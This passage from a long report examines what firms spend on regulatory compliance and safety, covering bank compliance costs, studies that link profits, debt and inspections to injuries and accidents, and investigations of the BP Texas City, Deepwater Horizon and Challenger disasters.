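The effect does not appear in banks' ordinary accounts. Alvero and colleagues compared banks above and below $10 billion in assets before and after the act, and found no significant rise in legal, data-processing, salary or similar expenses at the larger banks. They warn that this does not prove the rules cost nothing, because banks that shrank to avoid them distort the comparison.

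### How the share changes with firm size

Trebbi and colleagues found that, across the economy, the share of the wage bill spent on compliance peaks at firms with about 500 employees, where it is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. If a firm with 500 employees spent 1.5% of its wage bill on compliance, the smallest firms would spend about 1.0% and the largest 1.3%. Lawmakers exempt small firms from many rules, while large firms can spread the fixed costs and hire specialists. The researchers found no sign that differences in enforcement explain the pattern.

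The bank surveys seem to contradict this, since the smallest community banks report the highest shares. In 2024, the smallest quarter had under $188 million in assets, and a bank of that size may have only a few dozen employees. One possible reason is that the job-based method misses some compliance work at small banks. It gives all chief executives the same regulatory share, but the president of a tiny bank may spend a day each week reading new rules. Trebbi and colleagues tested for this kind of error with 14 million job advertisements and still found that mid-sized firms asked for the most compliance skills within the same occupation. That makes it more likely that small banks overestimate their shares, though job advertisements may also miss the compliance work a president does.

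BCG found that compliance departments take a larger share at the biggest global banks than at regional ones. This fits with stricter rules for big banks, and with small banks leaving more of the work to staff outside the department.

### Whether the spending made banks safer

None of these figures measures what the rules achieved. Trebbi and colleagues explicitly leave benefits out, and Alvero and colleagues estimate only costs.

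The Bank Policy Institute argues that much of the effort was wasted. Its best example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Federal Reserve examiners spent 25,000 hours on the bank in 2022 and rated it satisfactory overall. Of the 31 problems they had told it to fix by the end of that year, 13 concerned information technology and security, six its ability to meet withdrawals, and one interest rates. The institute concludes that the bank had too many examiners.

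The numbers show that a lot of supervision can miss the main danger, but not that less supervision would have found it. The bank also operated under loosened rules. The 2018 law had ended compulsory company-run stress tests for banks with less than $250 billion in assets, and this bank had about $200 billion. A stress test would have helped only if it had included a sharp rise in interest rates.

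The case for the post-2008 rules is stronger for capital than for compliance staff. The institute itself points out that large banks held far more capital than required and kept lending when the pandemic began in 2020. That strength came mostly from shareholders' money, which none of the staffing figures include.

More compliance effort doesn't reliably bring compliance, either. In early 2015, more than two years after HSBC's settlement, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen cited a press report that the settlement's compliance monitor was about to criticise the bank.

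### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

Community bankers named regulatory burden their top concern in CSBS's *Regulatory Burden Is Top Community Bank Concern in Annual Survey* (2024). A year later it ranked sixth, according to CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025). Compliance costs had probably changed much less. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst quoted in American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern*, thought bankers were reacting to changes they expected from the Trump administration's regulators rather than changes they had already seen.

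The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed tying its regulatory thresholds to inflation (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). As prices rise, a fixed threshold applies to more banks every year, even if the banks are no larger in real terms.

By July 2026, bankers were less hopeful. The latest quarterly poll by CSBS (2026) suggested that regulatory conditions might not be easing as much as the previous poll had indicated. Looser rules can also cost money at first, because banks have to rewrite procedures and retrain staff.

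## Statistical studies: what changes safety effort and what it buys

Economists study what makes firms safer by looking at firms whose profits, debts, legal liability or inspections changed, and comparing them with similar firms that had no such change.

These studies rarely include a safety budget. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) counted airline accidents because there were no adequate data on what airlines put into maintenance, staff and equipment. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) counted injuries, and noted that companies generally don't track their safety spending. One exception was Patterson-UTI Drilling, an oil and gas contractor, which estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010. That was 7% of its total income, or 32% of its selling, general and administrative expenses.

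The studies are therefore better evidence about what makes firms more or less safe than about what share of their money they should spend on safety. If injuries rise by 6% after a company takes on debt, it may have cut its training budget by 5% or by 50%, or kept the budget and made people work faster.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, using a model in which

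expected accidents = number of flights × exp(a + b × last year's profit margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from about 15% fewer accidents to a slight increase. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the effect was larger and more precise. That makes it less likely that the link is explained by some airlines having good managers who achieve both high profits and few accidents.

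Among the smaller airlines in the sample, the same rise in margin was associated with about 15–20% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because the FAA watched them more closely. Accident risk didn't rise after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes.

Accidents are rare, so Rose also looked at less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher margins were associated with more reported incidents at large ones. These figures are harder to interpret because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

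Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. In Rose's model, risk can move in only one direction as profits rise, so it could not have detected this pattern. The studies disagree most about airlines in serious financial trouble, which should be the most dangerous according to Rose's results but among the safest according to Madsen's.

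### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw had far more data, because injuries at work are much more common than plane crashes. They matched government injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009.

When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. The higher debt came before the extra injuries, not after them, so the cost of injuries probably didn't drive companies into debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared in comparisons of the same workplace over time.

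They then looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, which hurt companies with a lot of debt due. Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers more money to spend on their other businesses, such as chemical plants.

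The table shows how injury rates changed at the affected workplaces, compared with similar ones. The last column gives Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates for a much larger change in yearly cash flow, equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injury rate | Estimate for the larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits | More | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit crisis | Less | +2.8% | +11.9% |
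| Oil price multiplied by 2.7 | More | −3.2% | −8.4% |

The larger estimates depend on the assumption that injuries change in proportion to cash. The 11.9% estimate also looks too high, because the researchers' own figures for the credit crisis imply about 9%.

Each comparison has other weaknesses. The oil results come from only 19 companies. In the credit crisis, the affected workplaces were in different industries from the others, and their injury rates had already been following a different trend. The tax cut is the best of the three tests, because injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically before it. All three results are in the same direction, though, and one hidden cause is unlikely to explain them all.

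Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury reduces a company's value by about $99,000, through higher wages for risky jobs, lost working time and other costs, though they warn that this figure depends on many assumptions. A company short of cash may therefore skip a precaution that would pay for itself within a few years.

When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain the power to intervene in how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links such interventions to worse safety for ordinary employees and attributes this to pressure to cut costs.

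*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices went up. High prices make it more expensive to stop work. If a repair costs a mine ten tonnes of output, the delay costs $50,000 when the metal sells for $5,000 a tonne and $100,000 when the price doubles. When mines received extra cash without any change in the value of their output, injuries fell. Higher metal prices both bring in cash and make stoppages more expensive, and in these mines the second effect was larger.

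### Meeting earnings forecasts

Listed companies are also under pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts, because missing one by a cent can make the share price fall sharply. A company that only just meets a forecast is more likely to have cut something to get there, so *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at such companies with those at companies that missed or comfortably beat forecasts.

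Their sample covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They counted a company as just meeting the forecast if its earnings per share equaled the forecast or beat it by at most two cents. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that the median workplace in this group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the two researchers put the difference at roughly 12%.

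They suggest that companies cut safety spending and made people work faster or longer. Their evidence on spending is indirect, because they relied on unusual cuts in discretionary spending per employee, which also includes many costs unrelated to safety. Injuries were more common where those cuts were larger and where each employee produced more. But the higher output may not have come from managers trying to meet the forecast, since a rush of orders would also make staff busier and raise earnings.

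The gap was smaller where injuries cost managers more. In states with high premiums for workers' compensation insurance, injury rates at companies that just met forecasts were 4.8% lower than at similar companies in other states. Where unions were strong, the rates were more than 6% lower. The gap was also smaller at companies that sold a lot to the government, probably because agencies often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records.

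Later research mostly supports the link between market pressure and injuries. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

The same article describes a contrary result from 2020, that injuries fell in the two years after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. Such buyouts usually add a lot of debt, so Cohn and Wardlaw's results would suggest more injuries. But the new owners no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, and they wanted a clean safety record to show future buyers. This suggests that an owner's reasons for saving money can matter as much as how much money the company has.

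### Making Texas drillers insure themselves

In 2001, Texas passed a law aimed at judgment-proof firms, requiring oil and gas producers to buy private insurance against damage that their own assets couldn't cover. Insurers based premiums partly on each company's safety record, according to the American Economic Association.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then caused substantially less environmental damage and also produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production, which may have been doing more harm than good, stopped altogether. These findings rely on comparing small firms with large ones, which may also respond differently to other changes, such as changes in the price of oil.

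Much of the improvement came from a change in which firms did the drilling. Such a change can alter the share of revenue an industry spends on safety even if no firm changes its budget. Suppose two firms have equal revenue, and the first spends 1% of it on safety while the second spends 5%. If the second firm takes over all of the first's business and still spends 5%, the industry's share rises from 3% to 5%.

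When an oil or gas well reaches the end of its life, its owner must seal it to keep methane and polluted water from escaping. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that this typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well. A company with 50 old wells and $1 million in assets could therefore owe up to $9 million, nine times what it owns.

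Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that owners often sell low-earning wells, especially to companies with low revenue. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be sealed. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), the data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, and the sales may also save some costs. A small company may run an old well more cheaply than a large one, so avoiding the cleanup need not be the only motive.

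### The 1994 law on small aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 reduced the liability of small-aircraft makers, who had faced many lawsuits since the 1970s, some over aeroplanes they had built decades earlier. The act barred most claims against the makers of aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. About 65% of the small aircraft in the country were already over that age when the act took effect.

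Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small aircraft because of liability, soon started again.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the act to study the behaviour of aircraft owners and pilots. An owner who can sue the manufacturer after a crash has less reason to prevent one. If the manufacturer pays a share s of the loss L, then

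value of a precaution to the owner = (1 − s) × L × reduction in the chance of a crash

Suppose a crash costs an aircraft's owner $1 million, and the owner could recover 60% of that by suing the manufacturer. A better navigation instrument that lowers the chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000 saves $1,000 on average, but only $400 of this goes to the owner. If the instrument costs $700, the owner will buy it only after losing the right to sue.

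A change in liability usually affects both manufacturers and customers, so it is hard to tell whose behaviour changed the accident rate. Here the manufacturers had built the aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to improve them. The study could therefore compare aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the act, and attribute the difference to owners and pilots.

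The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when an aircraft lost its liability cover, as Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). An earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), gives 38%, but that came from a rough first calculation that the researchers didn't rely on.

Owners of these aircraft flew less, especially at night. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Less flying probably explains much of the fall in accidents. Owners who fly 10% less will have about 10% fewer accidents in a year even if each flight is as dangerous as before.

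The result also doesn't show that liability is bad for safety overall, because it doesn't account for the possibility that fear of lawsuits made manufacturers design safer aircraft in the first place.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability also made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new aircraft. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they blame for a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft. This left pilots flying older ones, and they estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly home-built aircraft, which crash more often.

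That estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates. Still, the case suggests that liability costs should not be counted as safety spending, because a manufacturer's payments for lawsuits and insurance could rise nearly ninefold while its customers became less safe.

### Random inspections

Financial and legal changes seldom affect firms at random, so the firms researchers compare may differ in hidden ways. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) largely avoided this problem by studying some inspections that California's workplace safety agency had chosen by lottery. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

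Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

This study is the strongest evidence here that more scrutiny makes people safer. For a workplace with five injuries a year, one additional inspection means about one fewer injury every two years. But the study covers everyday injuries in high-hazard industries and can't show whether inspections prevent rare disasters. It also doesn't measure what firms spent to fix the problems inspectors found.

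### Longer reviews of nuclear reactors

Regulators did not set the length of reactor reviews at random, but some reactors went through much longer reviews than others. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) compared how long regulators took to grant operating licences to 115 American reactors with how often those reactors later had problems. Owners must report events such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. Benson counted these reports from 1984, when the reporting rules became uniform, to 2020.

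A review that took 1% longer went with about 0.4% fewer reports. For larger differences, the relationship is

expected reports ∝ (length of review)^−0.4

Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before a 1971 court ruling that forced the AEC to do its own environmental assessments, and 82 months for those whose applications came after it. The later reviews took 3.9 times as long. Since 3.9^−0.4 is 0.58, the formula predicts 42% fewer reports. Other versions of the model predict 31% to 50% fewer.

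Benson compared reactors in the same year of operation and accounted for their age, size and builders' experience, but does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. Some reviews took longer because the utility ran short of money or no longer needed the power so soon, rather than because of closer scrutiny. The reports also rarely concern serious incidents.

Other kinds of scrutiny showed no benefit. Reactors had no fewer reports when their construction permits took longer to approve or when state governments raised more objections. One possible reason is that builders often started before finishing the design, so regulators had less to examine at the permit stage. Another is that many safety questions applied to every reactor. If a hearing about one plant leads to better emergency cooling at all of them, comparing plants won't show the benefit.

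Even if the whole effect were real, later improvements mattered much more. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, long after regulators had finished reviewing its original application. Delay also added heavily to interest costs, and Benson's study puts no dollar value on fewer reports, so its results can't show whether longer reviews were worth their cost.

### Reactors in competitive markets

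In the late 1990s and 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't and found no evidence that safety got worse, though some critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to raise profits. Safety improved on some measures, even though the sold reactors also produced more electricity.

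Similarly, Benson found that reactors filed about a sixth fewer reports after they left the traditional regulated system, but warns against treating the sale as the cause. Buyers may have picked plants that were already improving.

A reactor's owner can profit from safety because a fault that shuts the reactor down also stops its income. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for every day it is closed. Under traditional regulation, a utility could often recover much of its costs from customers, so it had less to lose from a shutdown. During a price boom, by contrast, a mine's owner loses more than usual by stopping for a repair, while the miners may bear most of the danger of carrying on.

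This reasoning applies best to faults that interrupt production. An emergency pump earns nothing in normal operation, and its owner may never find out whether it would have worked in a meltdown. Regulators require tests of such equipment, and failures appear in the reports. But accidents that damage a reactor core are too rare for a comparison of owners to show whether they have become less likely.

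## Accident investigations: budget cuts before refinery and offshore disasters

Disasters are too rare to study with the statistical methods that link debt and cash to everyday injuries, but investigators can reconstruct a single disaster from a company's budgets, audits and emails. One well-documented case is the explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused more than $1.5 billion in losses. The main account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board conducted 370 interviews and reviewed over 30,000 documents.

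### From an overfilled tower to an explosion

That morning, workers restarted a unit that helps make petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while none flowed out, which was contrary to the startup procedure. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room's display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed.

The liquid then overflowed into a pipe that ran down the side of the tower, and the pressure at the bottom opened three relief valves. These led to a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency releases whose stack was open to the air. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

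Money influenced several of these steps. Merritt (2007), the board's chair, told Congress that a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. BP and Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, both passed up chances to install one. In 1993, Amoco dropped a project to replace all such stacks because it would cost $400 million. In 2002, engineers planning a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether its pipe should be large enough to serve this one too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Connecting this unit would probably have cost more than $150,000, because that figure covered only the pipe.

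BP also saved on staff. In 1999 it merged two control-room jobs into one, and in 2001 it added a third unit to the combined job. Internal reviews had called for a second operator during startups, but BP didn't provide one for their full duration. By the day of the explosion, the operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

Other failures had less to do with budgets. BP put the trailers near the unit mainly for convenience. It had a computer system for recording when equipment exceeded its safe limits, but never switched on the feature that reported this to managers.

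### The cuts and the warnings

After merging with Amoco, BP told its businesses in 1999 to cut cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The Texas City refinery cut its fixed costs by 23% in the first year. One refinery manager thought the target was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to meet it in full.

In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut, this time in capital spending for 2005. The manager of the Texas City refinery objected and recovered less than half of the money.

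| Texas City spending | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | −52% |
| Maintenance | 1992–1999 | −41% |
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Capital spending on safety, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | −78% |
| Training department's budget | 1998–2004 | −50% |
| Maintenance | 2003–2004 | +33% |

The rows overlap because fixed costs include training and routine maintenance. The training figure covers several BP sites in the area, and Texas City received about 60% of that budget. Amoco made most of the cuts in fixed costs before BP took over.

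Managers had plenty of warning. A 2002 study raised serious concerns about a major accident, after more than 80 oil or gas leaks in two years. A follow-up that October linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance budgets. That month, the head of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode".

Three workers died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and a furnace fire caused $30 million in damage. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among them. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

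### Why the injury rate looked good

BP executives considered intervening at the Texas City refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. The refinery's rate was about a third of the industry average. But the official rate leaves out deaths, and most of the injuries it counts come from falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with the risk of a tower overflowing.

An imaginary plant has 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year, or 1 per 100 workers. Better handrails and driving rules reduce this to 12 injuries, or 0.6 per 100. Meanwhile, neglected equipment raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 180 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Expected injuries from explosions rise from 0.18 to 3.6 a year, but in 49 years out of 50 there is no explosion, and the plant reports an injury rate 40% lower than before.

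Measures of process safety at Texas City were getting worse. Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, after BP stopped counting them towards bonuses. Half of the bonus depended on cost targets and 10% on the injury rate, which was the only safety measure included. According to the site's safety plan, workers feared the consequences of reporting incidents, so the recorded injury rate could have been lower than the true rate.

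### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

The evidence on cost-cutting is less clear for the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and the resulting gas killed thousands of people. The refrigeration system meant to cool the tank was off, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service.

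The plant was losing money and had reduced its staff. Critics blamed cost-cutting for the poor maintenance and the shutdown of safety equipment. Union Carbide argued that an employee had deliberately put water in the tank, while Indian government scientists blamed the plant's design and operation. Sabotage, even if it happened, wouldn't explain why the safety equipment was unavailable. The main civil case was settled for $470 million in 1989, before a full trial could test these claims. In 2010, an Indian court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence.

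On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget. A commission appointed by President Barack Obama listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk, and found that seven saved time, including the decision to skip a test of the cement meant to seal the well.

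The rig cost around $1 million a day, so saving time saved money. The commission did not establish that this was the motive, and its chief counsel said he had found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety. In 2014, however, a federal judge ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and that a desire to save time and money had driven its decisions. Unlike the budget cuts at Texas City, these decisions concerned a single well that was already over budget, so they are weak evidence of how much BP should have spent on safety overall.

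### Would the same cuts have caused disasters elsewhere?

Because investigators seldom study plants that made similar cuts and had no disaster, they can't tell how much the cuts raised the risk.

In a hypothetical group of 100 refineries, six explode, four of them after deep budget cuts. An investigator who studies only those six will find cuts before two-thirds of the explosions. If 20 of the 100 refineries made such cuts, 20% of those exploded, compared with 2.5% of the rest, so cuts look very dangerous. If 60 made them, the rates were 6.7% and 5%, and cuts made little difference.

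The 25% challenge for 2005 applied to all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, examined all five and found that each had tolerated serious departures from safe practice. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, also overfilled during a startup, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

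The two refineries with the healthiest safety cultures, Carson and Cherry Point, joined BP in 2000, after the first round of cuts. This is consistent with the cuts having done harm, but the Baker panel believed that the two refineries' good cultures mostly predated BP. Five refineries with different histories are too few to show which explanation is right, and the panel did not study how often other companies made similar cuts safely.

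Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people rated an outcome as more predictable if they knew it had happened. At Texas City, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. Investigators see those startups as warnings, but operators could have taken them as evidence that the practice was safe.

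### More maintenance spending, worse equipment

A lack of money doesn't fully explain what went wrong at Texas City. By industry benchmarks, the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. Yet in 2004 it ranked 79th out of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run. Much of the recent increase in maintenance spending had gone towards unplanned shutdowns and repairs. Managers responded to the benchmarks by setting a goal to cut maintenance spending by 25%.

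Ranking refineries by their 2004 maintenance spending would therefore have put Texas City above its peers. The Baker panel noted that the industry's leaders in reliability are often not its biggest spenders on maintenance, and concluded that total funding doesn't determine how safe a refinery is. Much of the new money at Texas City also went to docks, storage tanks and utilities, although studies had found problems in the processing units too.

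BP's budgets had no separate line for safety. Refineries requested capital under three headings: legal requirements, long-term upkeep and new business opportunities. This made it hard for the panel to identify requests for safety spending or to check whether BP had refused any.

### Whether managers knew the risk

Leaders of BP's Texas City refinery described the risk in writing before the explosion, so their account does not reflect hindsight. In July 2004, they told a senior BP executive that they would rely on staff and procedures instead of new equipment wherever possible. They acknowledged that this would save capital but leave workers with a "shrinking margin for human error". They said BP would have to invest in its people to make the strategy work, but the training department had already lost half its budget and 20 of its 28 staff.

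BP denied that it had put profit before safety. Its chief executive, Lord Browne, said he had never rejected a request for money for safety measures (Beard, 2007, *BP denies putting profit over safety*). CBS News reported that BP's own investigation found no evidence that anyone had consciously put others at risk. The Baker panel did not see detailed budget requests and could not determine whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety money to cut costs.

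Browne's statement could be true even if the refineries were short of money. The panel wondered whether refinery managers had asked for less because they thought their superiors wanted low budgets. But the Texas City manager did ask for more for 2005, including money for safety and maintenance, and other BP executives refused much of it.

The documents are good evidence that managers accepted greater risk to save money, and that some of the cuts removed protection the refinery later needed. They can't show what budget would have been enough.

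### Spending and rules after the disasters

BP increased spending on maintenance, inspections and training at its five American refineries from $1.2 billion in 2005 to $1.5 billion in 2006. It planned to spend an average of $1.7 billion a year from 2007 to 2010. It also promised to remove stacks like the one at Texas City from all five refineries.

The penalties also grew after the explosion. In the previous 20 years, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had collected only $77,860 in fines from the refinery, despite at least ten deaths there. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then a record for the agency. The fine was about 2% of the refinery's 2004 profit of more than $1 billion. In 2009, OSHA proposed a further $87 million in penalties, mainly because BP had not fixed all the problems.

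The process safety rules that BP broke were partly a response to Bhopal. In 1990, after that disaster and an explosion in Texas that killed 23 people, Congress ordered regulators to write rules to prevent catastrophic accidents. But federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections of refineries between 1995 and March 2005. In 2007, OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections.

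The Chemical Safety Board (2007) also wanted OSHA to make companies assess how mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts would affect safety. The existing rules required such a review for a change of equipment or procedure but not for a 25% budget cut.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and regulated offshore safety. Congress had separated similarly conflicting duties when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission.

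### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Texas City, has just over 40 employees and no power to enforce its recommendations, although companies tend to follow them, according to TribLive. President Donald Trump proposed closing the board in his 2026 budget, but Congress gave it $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed the bill. The $1.5 billion lost at Texas City would fund the board at that level for more than a century.

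The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* again proposes ending the board's funding. In May, while the board was investigating a chemical disaster in Longview, Washington, OPB (2026) reported that this was Trump's sixth attempt. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, has lobbied to keep the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The council's members can learn from the board's investigations without paying for them directly.

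Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the board again urged the use of equipment that lets chemical plants shut off leaks remotely. The board's recommendations on this to OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency had been open for more than two years.

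## Accident investigations: NASA from Challenger to the Mars failures

Unlike an oil company, NASA has to publish its budget and staff numbers, so when it loses a spacecraft, Congress and outside investigators can check whether it had been cutting back on safety. A complete figure for safety spending is still hard to find because contractors do much of the work.

### Staff cuts before Challenger

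On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets after the rubber seals, called O-rings, failed.

That spring, Senator Al Gore revealed that between 1970, during the Apollo Moon landings, and 1985, NASA had cut 70% of the staff who monitored the quality of its work, Time magazine reported. Their share of NASA's workforce fell by less than 70% if the whole agency was also shrinking. For example, if quality staff were 5% of the workforce in 1970 and the agency then shrank by 30%, their share would have fallen to 2.1%, a drop of 57%.

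The House Committee on Science and Technology was more cautious than Gore. Its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) said that cuts "may" have fallen disproportionately on safety, reliability and quality staff at NASA headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. NASA told the committee that its staffing had been adequate. The committee also found that NASA relied increasingly on contractors and the Defense Department for this work, so the work probably shrank less than the number of NASA employees doing it.

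### The "silent safety program"

President Ronald Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, so they wrote of a "silent safety program".

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned Marshall managers in a conference call that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

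NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. Together that was less than 2% of the office's time. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director in charge of developing the Shuttle hardware that the quality staff were supposed to check.

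These offices missed a clear pattern. The first nine Shuttle flights produced only one case of O-ring damage in the type of joint that later failed, but more than half of the next 16 flights had such problems. The commission suspected that a leak test was the cause, because NASA had doubled the test's air pressure and the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the seals from hot gas. Nobody had analysed the trend, and problem reports wrongly listed the joint as having a working backup seal.

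The Rogers Commission concluded that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the Challenger accident. Some of the problems it found had causes other than a lack of staff. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring its centres to report many flight-safety problems to the Shuttle programme's managers. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center had submitted this change himself, to streamline the system.

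The House committee put more blame on bad technical decisions. Managers at every level had heard about the damaged seals. In August 1985, Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the problem, and the headquarters director for reliability and quality assurance attended. Nobody at the meeting recommended grounding the Shuttle. This makes it doubtful that one more safety representative on the January call would have stopped the launch.

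Both investigations also blamed schedule pressure. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, mainly to lower the cost per flight. The committee found that NASA's contracts rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets more than safety.

### Rebuilding the safety organisation

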